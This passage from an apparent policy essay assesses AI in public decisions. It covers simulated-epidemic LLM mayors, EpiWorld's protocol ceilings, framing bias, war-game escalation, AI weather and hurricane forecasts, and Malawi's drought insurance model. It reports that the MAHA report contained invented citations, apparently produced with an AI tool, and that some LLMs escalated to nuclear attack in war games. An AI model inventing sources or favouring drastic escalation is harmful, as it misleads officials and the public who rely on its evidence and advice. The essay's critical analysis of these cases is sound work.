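The most instructive difference between the two systems is how they handled people they knew little about. Eva's designers used some of their scarce tests to learn more about them. NHS Digital filled in missing data with high-risk values as a precaution, which hid the uncertainty inside a single score. It could instead have used that score to offer an early vaccine, and asked patients for their missing weight or ethnicity before advising them to shield. Contacting 430,000 people would have taken effort, but the health service was already sending letters to everyone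 it added.

The right to object also helped only people whom QCovid wrongly placed on the list. They received a letter and could ask their GP to take them off. People whose records omitted a serious illness received nothing, so they had no reason to suspect a mistake and waited longer for a vaccine unless their GP happened to check. Infected travellers whom Eva did not select also went undetected, but Eva regularly tested people who seemed safe, so the results would eventually show if a whole group was riskier than it appeared.

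## What do language models advise when officials consult them?

Officials could use QCovid only for the question it was built to answer, but they can ask a language model almost anything and get back a proposal with reasons. Nobody has to write down an objective first, so the goal comes partly from the wording of the request and partly from the model's training. Most of the evidence on the quality of this advice comes from simulated epidemics in which researchers let a language model make the decisions and count the resulting infections.

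### A mayor with a paragraph of theory

In *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026) gave GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, the role of mayor in a city of one million people. Each week of a simulated year, the model receives the latest case numbers, the current level of restrictions and a few past weeks from its memory, mostly recent ones. From week 6, it forecasts the next week's cases, sets a shutdown level between 0 and 100%, and outputs a one- or two-sentence explanation. The epidemic follows the SEIR model with a reproduction number of 2. A full shutdown cuts transmission by 80%, so stopping the growth while nearly everyone is still susceptible requires a shutdown of at least 62.5%.

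The experiment has two versions of the city and four versions of the mayor. In the first city, people ignore the disease unless the government acts. In the second, they become more careful as cases rise, and at 2,000 new cases a day their caution alone halves transmission. The mayor is either a single agent or the average of ten separate answers from the same model. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested each type with and without an extra paragraph explaining that infections cause more infections, that the number of susceptible people falls, and that restrictions reduce later infections at an economic cost. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times. The table compares total infections with those under a single-agent mayor without the paragraph.

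| Mayor | City where only the government acts | City where people also become careful |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the paragraph | About a third fewer | About a third fewer |
| Average of ten without it | About a third more | Slightly more |
| Average of ten with it | About half as many | About a third fewer |

Without the paragraph, the model mostly tightened restrictions after cases rose and relaxed them after cases fell. With it, the model tightened them earlier and more strongly. In the second city, all four mayors reduced transmission by similar amounts on average over the year, so the informed ones prevented infections mainly through better timing. The differences between mayors were also smaller there, because the public's caution partly made up for a slow mayor's delay.

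Besides theory, the paragraph gave the mayor of the first city a prediction that people would ignore the disease without restrictions and would comply with any that the government imposed. This was true in the simulation, but no real mayor could be sure of it. The model could also have taken the paragraph's emphasis on stronger shutdowns leading to fewer infections as a hint to shut down more. However, the model's forecasts improved too, which suggests that it used the explanation and did not just follow a hint. Testing a paragraph of the same length that emphasized the costs of a shutdown would help to separate these two effects, but the study does not include such a test.

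Other instructions in the prompt pushed the model towards mild measures. The mayor was to keep the city open by default and impose restrictions only when case numbers clearly justified them. The prompt also included a comparison figure of about 700 flu cases a week in flu season. But the number it presented as the past week's epidemic cases was a daily average, so an epidemic with 700 new cases a day, or 4,900 a week, would look no worse than ordinary flu. This may have delayed restrictions under every version of the mayor.

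The language model, acting as mayor, is told to balance health against the economy, but the study measures only infections, transmission and forecast errors. It shows that a short explanation can make the model control an epidemic better, but it doesn't show whether the explanation also led to a better balance between health and the economy.

### Why averaging ten answers made things worse

Averaging several estimates usually makes the result more reliable, so the poor performance of the ten uninformed agents is surprising. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one bad answer, such as lifting all restrictions, can have too much influence on the average, but this can't be the whole explanation. If nine agents choose a 50% shutdown and the tenth chooses none, the average is 45%, and the reproduction number rises only from 1.2 to 1.28. A single mayor who gave the tenth agent's answer would lift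 every restriction for a week.

Their other suggestion, that averaging reinforces inertia, fits the results better. Averaging removes random mistakes but keeps any mistake that most of the answers share. If the model usually responds too slowly, averaging makes the response too slow every week and removes the occasional strong response that might have brought the outbreak under control. When the paragraph corrected the shared tendency, averaging removed the remaining random mistakes and produced the best results in the first city.

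Statistical analysis of the decisions supports this explanation. In the first city, the uninformed group set restrictions in any one week about 2 percentage points lower than a single uninformed mayor in the same circumstances. Because each decision stayed close to the previous ones, the gap would grow to roughly 11 points if cases remained the same.

The same analysis shows that the model responded to a sudden rise in cases but hardly at all to case numbers that had stayed high for months. An extra 1,000 cases in the past week raised the shutdown level by about 7 points, but an extra 1,000 cases in the remembered weeks lowered it by about 7 points. An official who consulted the model every week might not notice the response weakening, because each answer would look reasonable next to the last one.

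Asking one model ten times is a poor substitute for asking ten advisers. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's pooled forecasts benefited from combining different methods, whose errors could partly cancel out. An agency that wants a second opinion would do better to ask a different model or a person.

### Moving the same journeys to different weeks

In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, each US state has its own agent, which controls only when people travel in from other states. Suppose 80,000 people would travel from one state to another over eight weeks, or 10,000 a week. The agent can allow 5,000 in the first week and 15,000 in the fourth, but the total must stay at 80,000.

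Each cycle lasts six weeks in the main test. At the start, the agents receive estimates of how many people in each state are susceptible, infected or recovered, along with figures for past and expected travel. They exchange messages about their risks and plans, and each agent then divides the travellers from every other state among the coming weeks. A simulator calculates the resulting infections, and the cycle repeats. In one cycle, Mississippi's agent rated New Mexico and Virginia high-risk and postponed much of the travel from both.

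The main test covered Arizona, Mississippi, New Mexico, Texas and Virginia from April to December 2020. The agents' schedules reduced total infections by 25.7% and deaths by 34.0% compared with what the researchers call real-world policy. A simple rule based on changes in infections and deaths also beat that policy, but by less, and random schedules did worse. The abstract gives different reductions, 39.0% for infections and 27.0% for deaths, without linking them to a particular experiment. In a larger test of 20 states, the agents prevented more than 2.6 million infections and 25,000 deaths.

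These gains are large for only moving the same journeys to different weeks, especially once the virus is already spreading within every state. The agents' prompts also included the actual volume of travel for the weeks ahead, which no official would know. The simulator did not always match the historical record closely, with a fit (R², where 1 is perfect) of 0.66 for Arizona's cases and 0.56 for New Mexico's deaths. If the researchers compared simulated results under the agents with recorded results under the real policy, some of the apparent gain could be simulator error.

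The gains were also uneven across the 20 states tested. Schedules that covered four weeks at a time produced slightly higher death rates than the real policy in Mississippi, Texas, Utah and Virginia. The researchers also projected the results 180 days beyond 2020 by repeating the average daily increase from the last 14 days of the year, and they report about half as many infections as under the real policy. This projection adds little evidence because it ignores vaccination, immunity and the seasons.

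Each agent's only goal in the prompt is to slow the spread of disease. Stopping all travel would serve that goal, but the rule that total travel must stay the same prevents an agent from recommending it. The score doesn't include the harm caused by postponing a journey, so a worker who has to wait five weeks to start a job in another state counts the same as a tourist who changes a hotel booking. The researchers also assume that travellers comply, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

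Even the fairness score leaves out some harm. The researchers also tested an alternative in which each state could halve travel from one high-risk state for two weeks, and the diverted travellers went elsewhere. Infections fell by more than half in Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas but rose by more than 10% in Arizona and Virginia. The fairness score measures how evenly the states share the improvement, but it counts any worsening as zero, so Arizona is scored as if its infections had not changed. Arizona officials would probably object to that choice, but they would have to read the formula to discover it.

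### A language model with a simulator and a rulebook

Memon and colleagues built EpiWorld, which supports the language model with a learned epidemic model, fixed protocols and lessons stored from simulated outbreaks. The table shows how much each planner reduced hospital admissions over eight weeks compared with the historical policy. The first column uses data from the US Omicron wave, and the other two use artificial COVID-19 epidemics.

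| Planner | Omicron data, EpiWorld's own model | Artificial data, EpiWorld's own model | Artificial data, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement learning program | 37.5% | 13.9% | 14.7% |
| Language model, basic version | 46.0% | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| With a fixed set of skills | 48.0% | 17.8% | 19.6% |
| With skills and stored lessons | 59.3% | 22.0% | 25.5% |

The second simulator partly addresses the problem of using one model both to choose a plan and to evaluate it. The planners ranked in the same order there, and the full system did slightly better than its own model had predicted. However, the second simulator also generated the artificial data used to train EpiWorld's model. The test shows that the system did not merely exploit errors in its own model, but it does not show that either simulator resembles a real epidemic. The Omicron result could not be checked this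 way, because the real data did not come from a simulator. The 59.3% therefore depends entirely on EpiWorld's own model, which also produced the estimate that the historical policy had already reduced admissions from 1,544 to 406 per 100,000 people.

The language model itself seems to help. Memon and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule that used the same tools and chose stricter measures as the outbreak became more severe. In the second simulator, the rule reduced admissions by 21.4%, while the basic language model reduced them by 36.5%. The average strictness of their measures was almost the same, so the language model's advantage came from choosing when and where to apply them.

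EpiWorld's uncertainty estimates were less reliable. Five separately trained copies of the epidemic model each make a forecast, and the spread between the forecasts gives a range. Ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained about 68% overall and 73% for hospital admissions. Admissions would therefore fall outside the range more than five times as often as a hospital relying on it would expect. The spread was still useful for comparing forecasts, since it was widest where the errors were largest.

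The stored lessons helped in outbreaks like the ones they came from but not always in others. When Memon and colleagues applied lessons from the Omicron wave to a simulated first wave, in which nobody had immunity, the outcome was 12.1% worse. Most of the difference came from Nevada, where hospital admissions rose by 29.5%, compared with about 3.6% across the other four states.

The researchers give two explanations for this failure. The first is that extra restrictions achieved little during Omicron, so the system learned to predict small effects from them and responded too weakly to the first wave. The second is that the model trained on real data predicted too many Omicron admissions, and the lesson corrected this by lowering the model's estimates. The model of the first wave already predicted too few admissions, so the same correction increased its error. If the second explanation is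 right, some of the "lessons" are corrections for one model's errors and contain little knowledge about epidemics. Memon and colleagues recommend collecting separate lessons for each setting, but at the start of a new pandemic there would be no real outbreak to collect them from.

### Who decided that a lockdown was not on the list?

EpiWorld's protocols, which draw on guidance from bodies such as WHO and CDC, set the strictest measure that the language model should propose before each decision. Across 2,640 decisions based on real US data, this limit was hand hygiene in 42% of cases, mild measures in 21%, some kind of closure in 37% and a full stay-at-home order in none.

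Despite the ceiling, about 41% of the language model's proposals were outside the limits. Nearly all of these (39% of all proposals) kept masking and testing in place while a wave was declining and the protocols had already lowered the ceiling. Memon and colleagues consider this almost no burden. They call only the remaining 2% (about 50 proposals) unsafe, and the system refers these to a person for approval.

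That is reassuring if masking is almost no burden, but people disagreed strongly about that during COVID-19. A parent who objects to months of masking at school would not consider those proposals harmless. By deciding which breaches needed human attention, the system's designers also decided whose objections mattered.

Leaving out a stay-at-home order is a more important choice. Public health guidance uses words such as "proportionate", which someone has to translate into code that allows some measures and rules out others. A low ceiling on restrictions is defensible for the period these data cover, when vaccines were increasingly available. For a deadlier disease with no vaccine, it could rule out the only measures that would stop the outbreak. In the earlier example with a reproduction number of 2.5, a ceiling that allowed only a 50% cut in contacts would let the epidemic keep growing whatever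 the language model recommended.

The protocols include a check that a government has the legal authority to impose a lockdown, so they might permit one in a worse outbreak. But an official who reads that the system made 2,640 decisions without calling for a stay-at-home order could mistake the result of the designers' rule for a finding about lockdowns.

Removing the ceiling would also be a policy choice. The tests score the system on hospital admissions but not on the burden of restrictions, so without a ceiling it could improve its score by recommending a lockdown even for a small benefit. The ceiling takes the place of a penalty for restrictions in the score, which is a good reason for governments to set it themselves and publish it.

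Smaller choices in the code also affect the advice. If the software can't read the language model's answer, it selects the moderate level of restrictions. The stored lessons are labeled with a state's political leaning, population and access to healthcare, so two states with similar outbreaks could receive different advice partly because of how they vote. Political leaning may help to predict whether people will comply, but officials would want to know that the system uses it.

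### Do AI systems prefer harsh measures or mild ones?

Little direct evidence exists on whether language models recommend harsher measures than human experts would. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (2025) comes close to testing this. It used language models to simulate how a population would respond to six vaccination policies, then compared the resulting ranking of the policies with one by experts. The policies were weak and strong versions of incentives, ambassadors and mandates.

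The experts ranked the strong mandate as the most effective policy, and all four simulations ranked it first or second. The simulations also ranked the strong ambassador policy first or second, but the experts ranked it fourth. The experts ranked the weak mandate third, while the simulations ranked it between fourth and sixth. The models therefore predicted a larger effect from persuasion and a smaller effect from mild compulsion than the experts did. These rankings cover only expected impact, so they don't show what a model would recommend after considering cost or personal freedom.

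A reinforcement learning program, though not a language model, offers a useful comparison. In *A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations*, Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) trained the program on COVID-19 data from 186 countries and compared its choices with those of governments. Governments did nothing in 57% of their decisions. The program never chose a national lockdown, and the researchers describe its strategy as balanced and moderate.

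The word "moderate" is misleading here because the study's middle level of travel restriction is a suspension of flights, which the program chose in about 98% of its decisions. Many people would regard a nearly permanent ban on flights as extreme. The program's objective included infections, deaths and recoveries but not the cost of restrictions, so suspending flights indefinitely carried no penalty.

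Its avoidance of lockdowns also needs explaining, since an objective that leaves out costs would normally favour the strictest measure that works. One possible reason is that governments tend to impose lockdowns when infections are rising, which can make lockdowns look ineffective in past data. If so, it avoids lockdowns more because of a flaw in the data than because it strikes a sensible balance.

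Language models also have default priorities, which can affect their advice even when nobody asks for a value judgement. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examined how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided social budgets for Spain and Germany. The study attributes the models' shared bias to their training data, because housing and youth unemployment get far more attention in public debate than pensions and long-term health spending. GPT-4o and DeepSeek adapted only weakly to the differences between the two countries, even though the prompts described them. An official who asks for "a balanced budget" could therefore get one whose priorities reflect what people write about most.

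### What simulated wars suggest about prompts

Research on simulated international crises has found a clearer preference for drastic action. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier study by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played eight countries over 14 days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Another study found large differences between models, so it would be too strong to say that language models in general are aggressive.

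Elbaum and Panter repeated a simplified version of the war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tested several ways to make it escalate less. They report the average escalation score for each country, where a lower score means less escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Ask the model to plan around risks before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
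| Make its answers less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask it to consider de-escalation before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

The last change also eliminated nuclear attacks, although some escalation remained. A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%, much less than the epidemic paragraph changed Jennifer's decisions. General knowledge may help less than an instruction that points to the desired result.

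Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that an agency shouldn't judge a model by its behaviour under a careless prompt. But the game did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a prompt that made a model give in too easily would also have scored well. In an epidemic, a prompt that urges restraint could prevent an unnecessary lockdown or delay a necessary one. The uninformed mayors did too little, and a calming prompt would probably have made their decisions worse.

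### The same numbers in different words

Jennifer's paragraph contained new information, so it was reasonable for the model to change its decisions. Rewording that adds no information should not affect the advice. In the earlier example with three plans, an adviser could truthfully describe the moderate measures as saving 3,800 people or as leaving 1,200 to die.

Psychologists have long known that the way a choice is described affects what people choose. *CogBias* (2026) discusses a classic problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. On average, both save 200. People tend to choose the certain option when they read that 200 people will be saved under it, and the gamble when they read instead that 400 will die under the certain option. *CogBias*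 cites research that found similar effects in language models, and sometimes stronger ones in models trained to follow instructions.

More information doesn't reliably stop wording from changing a model's choice. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between a safe option and a gamble, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The models could first open a few of seven cards with further details. Even with the cards, the gap between how often a model chose the safe option under each wording rarely fell to 10 percentage points or less, and for two models it stayed at 28 to 66 points. Most of the extra details counted against the gamble, so where the gap did shrink, the cards may simply have pushed the model towards the safe option.

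The effect can be much larger outside health. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a voting problem that set individual interests against those of the group. The models chose a particular option in 4.3% of answers under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one.

*FramingQA* (2026), a test covering law, medicine and finance, found that models with moderate accuracy could have almost no consistency, often answering a question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. An agency that tests a model with only one version of each question could therefore think it much more dependable than it is.

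These results may not apply to every current model. *FramingQA* used open models that answered directly, without reasoning first, and the study with the information cards also left out reasoning models. The latter cites a 2026 study by Ge and colleagues, which found that reasoning models were largely unaffected by whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses. Choosing a reasoning model is therefore a sensible precaution, but staff can also test the advice by asking the same question in terms of lives saved and then lives lost, and by reversing the order of the options. If the recommendation changes, it depends on how the question is presented, and the decision needs closer attention.

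### Evidence that did not exist

Officials can also use language models to find sources or draft the documents that justify a policy. In May 2025, the Trump administration's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report on children's health that criticised the food supply, pesticides and prescription drugs. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented it as a common scientific basis for policy. NOTUS, a nonprofit news outlet, found that some of the cited studies did not exist.

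PolitiFact's *MAHA report AI fake citations* identifies at least seven incorrect citations in the MAHA report. Four cited papers that did not exist, and three misrepresented the findings of real ones. BioSpace's *Fake Citations Plague RFK Jr.'s MAHA Report* mentions two missing studies that supposedly linked drug advertising to increased prescribing for children. These citations supported claims about policy, not just background detail.

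Some researchers whose real papers the report cited also objected. According to Fortune (2025), Mariana Figueiro told NOTUS that the report had drawn inaccurate conclusions from her study of screen time and sleep. The report described the college students in her study as children and named the wrong journal. Another researcher said that her team's review had compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo, and had not included psychotherapy.

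White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt played down the errors as "formatting issues" and said the report would be updated, according to Michigan Public's *White House acknowledges problems in RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' report* (2025). She also said the errors did not negate the report's substance. The administration later replaced the online version. The errors went beyond formatting, since the report cited a paper that doesn't exist and presented a study of adults as a study of children.

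KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* reported that the White House had not confirmed any use of AI. When reporters asked, Leavitt referred them to the health department, which did not reply to PolitiFact. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the watchdog site Retraction Watch, told The New York Times that the errors were typical of generative AI but that he did not know whether AI was involved.

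The best evidence is the term "oaicite", a citation marker that OpenAI's models use, which The Washington Post found in some of the links, according to eWeek's *Alleged AI Controversy*. The marker strongly suggests that someone used an OpenAI tool for at least some of the references, but it doesn't show whether the tool also wrote the text or influenced the conclusions. iAfrica reported that the Post also found that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once. This is weaker evidence because a report can have good reasons to cite the same paper twice.

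Software that checks whether each cited paper exists could have caught the four invented titles before publication, but not the report's misrepresentation of three real papers, which only someone who knew what those papers said would notice. The human oversight that CDC's guidance on research agents calls for would therefore have to include reading the sources. If the only study behind a claim turns out not to exist, correcting the reference is not enough. The claim has no support until someone finds real evidence for it, and officials may have to change the recommendation that relied on it.

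## How do these risks appear in floods, fires and storms?

When a flood or wildfire threatens a town, officials may have only a few hours to decide whether to tell people to leave, whereas a health agency can withdraw a report and correct its citations over several weeks. Mistakes are also harder to correct. A government that restricts social contact too late in an epidemic can still tighten the rules, but people who stay at home until the road floods may have no way out.

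Models have little data to learn from when events are rare. An epidemic produces new case counts every day, but a particular valley may flood badly only once in several decades. Local detail also matters more than in an epidemic, because a few metres of elevation can determine whether a house floods, and a forecast that is accurate for a county overall may be wrong for a particular street. Finally, warnings protect only people who believe them and can act on them.

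### When is it worth evacuating?

Suppose that evacuating a town costs £10 million in transport, shelter and lost business, and would avoid £200 million of losses if a flood came. (The £200 million includes a value for the lives saved, so it depends on the judgements about valuing life discussed earlier.) Evacuating costs £10 million whether or not the flood comes. Staying put costs nothing if the town stays dry and £200 million if it floods, which is an average of p × £200 million, where p is the probability of a flood. Evacuating is therefore the better choice when:

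p × L > C, or p > C/L

C is the cost of acting, and L is the loss that acting would avoid. Here the threshold, C/L, is 10/200, or 5%, so officials should order an evacuation when the probability of a flood is above 5%, even if the flood will probably not happen.

Suppose a model gives a 3% probability of flooding when the true figure is 8%. The model's figure implies an expected loss of £6 million, less than the cost of evacuating, so a system that applies the formula will recommend staying. The true expected loss is £16 million, so following the advice costs the town an average of £6 million more than evacuating would. Over 100 such occasions, the town would suffer about eight floods that it could have prepared for. The opposite mistake, a forecast of 8% when the truth is 3%, wastes an average of £4 million. An error from 40% to 50% is twice as large as either but does no harm here, because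 both figures are far above the threshold.

People can't easily tell from experience whether a model makes such errors. If a town received ten forecasts of a 3% chance of flooding and the true probability was 8% each time, there would still be a 43% chance that no flood occurred and the model looked reliable.

The threshold also changes over time. If officials wait until only half the residents can get out, the avoidable loss falls to £100 million. If the cost is still £10 million, the threshold rises to 10%, and a probability of 8% no longer justifies the order. If officials wait for a more certain forecast, it may arrive too late to be useful.

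### What repeated false alarms do to the sum

If officials evacuate whenever the probability of a flood is 8%, about 23 out of 25 evacuations will be false alarms. Residents who have left home several times for nothing may ignore the next order, even though these false alarms don't show that the model or the decision was bad.

An agency can add this to the calculation. Let F be the future harm that a false alarm does by weakening trust. It occurs only if officials act and no flood comes, which has a probability of 1 − p, so evacuating is worthwhile when:

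p × L > C + (1 − p) × F, or p > (C + F)/(L + F)

| Future harm from a false alarm | Threshold | Evacuate at 8%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Yes |
| £5 million | 7.3% | Yes |
| £10 million | 9.5% | No |

A harm of £10 million is plausible. If one false alarm led one resident in twenty to ignore the next genuine warning, and losses were spread evenly among residents, the town would lose 5% of the £200 million benefit, or £10 million. But a flood without a warning also damages trust. If that harm is valued at £50 million, the third threshold falls from 9.5% to 7.7%, and evacuation is again the right choice at 8%. A system whose objective ignores both effects on trust will probably recommend too many evacuations. An agency may order too few if the only complaints it hears are about false alarms.

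People can tire of warnings even when the earlier danger was real. The environmental news site Grist describes a rainstorm that hit Montecito, California, a few weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017. Santa Barbara County told everyone in the wildfire's "voluntary evacuation zone" to stay alert and be ready to go. Most of them should have left immediately, but many took the notice as optional, and others did not want to evacuate twice in a month. The storm caused a mudslide that killed 23 people and injured more than 160. A chatbot that makes alerts quicker to write could add to this fatigue if agencies send more of them.

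### Can AI forecast weather that has never happened before?

Physics-based weather models solve equations for how air, heat and moisture move. AI weather models instead learn from decades of past weather, and can produce a forecast in minutes. By 2025 the best AI models were more accurate on average than physics-based ones. But disasters often involve conditions outside the past record, where distribution shift should reduce a learned model's accuracy most.

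In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a high-resolution physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They tested the models on every temperature and wind speed in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its location and month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can account for thousands because each point on the map counts separately.

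Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on ordinary days, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit at each location.

Judging forecasts only on days when a record occurred has a flaw that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. A model that forecast a record every day would never miss one, and the test would not count its false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also judged the models on days when the forecast was above the old record, and HRES still performed best. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods on data from 2022 and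 found that the ranking depended heavily on the method.

The table combines their counts of misses and false alarms with the evacuation example, per 100 heat records that occurred. The last two columns assume that officials act whenever a model forecasts a record, and that acting avoids £200 million of losses if the record occurs. A heat record would rarely justify an evacuation, so the sums are only illustrative.

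| Model | Records forecast | False alarms | Net saving if acting costs £10 million | Net saving if acting costs £100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 | £9.1 billion | −£4.6 billion |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | £5.4 billion | About zero |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | £5.0 billion | £1.6 billion |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | £3.3 billion | About zero |

Almost two-thirds of the records that HRES forecast did not happen, but it is still by far the best choice when acting costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. Aurora, a newer AI model, is best when acting is expensive. The two are equally useful when the cost of acting is about 23% of the avoidable loss. An agency that compares the models only on accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one for its purpose.

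Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar amounts of information about coming extremes and differed mainly in how readily they forecast them. Developers usually train AI models of this kind to minimise the average error, which favours forecasts near the middle of the possible outcomes. If there is a 10% chance of record heat, such a forecast will be well below the record.

### What has improved since

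Newer AI models address this by producing many possible forecasts, called an ensemble. If three of 50 forecasts show a flood, an official can read that as a probability of about 6% and compare it with the threshold. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such AI systems, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's 50-member physics-based ensemble for 2022.

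The AI systems did better on heat extremes, including records, on every continent and at every forecast length from 12 hours to five days. Between 39 and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21% for WeatherGen. This is the most telling result for emergency planning, because an official who estimated the probability of temperatures that high by counting forecasts would have got zero in those cases, and so would not have acted however low the threshold was. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than every physics-based forecast made 36 hours ahead and every one made 12 hours ahead.

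The physics-based ensemble also underestimated the probability of records, which occurred 1.48 times as often as its forecasts implied. If the same ratio applied to every forecast, a 3.5% forecast would correspond to an actual probability of about 5.2%, just over the 5% threshold. For WeatherNext 2, the ratio was close to 1.

A standard statistical correction fixed much of the physics-based ensemble's problem. When Wessel and colleagues applied it, the share of records above every forecast fell to between 9 and 16%, about the same as for the AI systems. But the corrected forecasts gave records too high a probability and still scored worse overall.

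The AI advantage was smaller at individual weather stations, where 50 to 52% of records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The ranking also depends on which reconstruction of past weather is treated as the truth. Against one of two standard reconstructions, the AI systems did worse than the physics-based ensemble on some measures. The two contain roughly 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022, but only about 317,000 appear in both. The study covers only temperature in a single year, so it does not settle how AI would handle unprecedented rainfall.

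Together, these studies show that AI models that give a single best guess do have the weakness Zhang and colleagues found in 2018 and 2020. That weakness is no longer a good reason to prefer an uncorrected physics-based ensemble for forecasting extreme heat.

### An extra day before a hurricane

The clearest gains have been in hurricane forecasting. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A city that needs two days to evacuate could therefore give the order a day earlier with no loss of accuracy, or at the usual time with fewer false alarms.

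The US National Hurricane Center began using the model in 2025. That season, its three-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 123 km, compared with 151 km for the center's official forecasts and 190 km for the European physics-based model, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). The center also relied largely on the AI model to forecast that Hurricane Melissa, then an 80 mph Category 1 storm, would reach Category 5, the top of the scale, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Melissa struck Jamaica almost three days later as one of the most intense Atlantic hurricanes on record. AI models therefore do not always make extremes too mild, though one storm cannot establish a general rule.

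The European Centre's AI model predicted storms' paths very well in 2025 but showed essentially no skill at predicting their strength, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Michael Brennan, director of the US National Hurricane Center, attributes part of Google's improvement in predicting strength to training on detailed records of past hurricanes. Earlier AI models had learned only from general weather data.

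Three days before landfall, the main physics-based models forecast that Hurricane Isaias would hit Louisiana or Mississippi. Google's newer model had forecast a Florida landfall since the first advisory, and Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October 2026 as a Category 2 storm. It killed at least four people and cut power to more than 670,000 customers. An evacuation based on the physics-based models could have moved people out of the wrong stretch of coast.

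The official forecast, which blends several models with human judgement, was still 20 to 40% more accurate than Google's model at predicting Isaias's strength. The AI model also poorly predicted the path of another storm, Simon. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. An agency that automatically applied a 5% threshold to each new run might order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it by the afternoon.

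### Earlier flood warnings

Google also forecasts river floods, in some cases days ahead. According to Google's *Ask a Scientist*, the system covers 150 countries, where more than 2 billion people live. In 2026 the company added forecasts of urban flash floods. Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* cites a 60% reduction in flash-flood damage from 12 hours' notice. If a flood would cause £200 million of damage without warning, that notice would avoid £120 million, so a £10 million response would be worthwhile if the flood's probability were above about 8%.

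The 60% figure describes what early warnings can achieve in general, not the measured effect of Google's forecasts, which depends on whether people receive them and can act. The accuracy of the river forecasts is also in dispute. *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, an independent assessment, argues that the supporting evidence relies heavily on subjective choices whose effects Google's researchers had not assessed. The forecasts are likely to help most in countries that have no other flood warnings, but those countries often have the fewest river gauges for checking them.

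### The drought that an insurance model missed

Even when the weather data are right, someone has to work out how the weather will affect people. In 2015 the government of Malawi paid about $4.7 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an insurer set up through the African Union. Under the policy, a computer model called Africa RiskView determined the payout, so that money would arrive quickly without a long survey of the damage.

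The model used fixed calculations rather than machine learning. It compared satellite estimates of rainfall with the water that a chosen crop needs, used poverty data to estimate how many people a shortfall would affect, and converted that number into the cost of helping them. Malawi would receive money if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people would be affected and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million.

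A severe drought followed, and the president declared an emergency in April 2016. In May the government, with United Nations agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model estimated 20,594, so the insurance policy paid nothing. The model also placed those people in the central region, although the south was worst affected, according to *The wrong model for resilience*, a report for the charity ActionAid (Reeves, 2017).

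The rainfall data matched the readings from Malawi's own gauges, but the model was wrong about the maize farmers were growing. When it announced the correction, African Risk Capacity (2016) explained that the model assumed a variety that takes 120 to 140 days to mature, whereas many farmers had switched to a 90-day one. Slower maize can recover if rain returns later in the season, but the 90-day variety could not, because the dry spell came just as it most needed water.

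Correcting the crop raised the model's figure from 20,594 to about 2 million, which crossed the threshold. African Risk Capacity announced a payout of about $8.1 million on 14 November 2016, and Malawi received it in January 2017. The government had planned to receive the money in May and start distributing food by August. The payout covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response.

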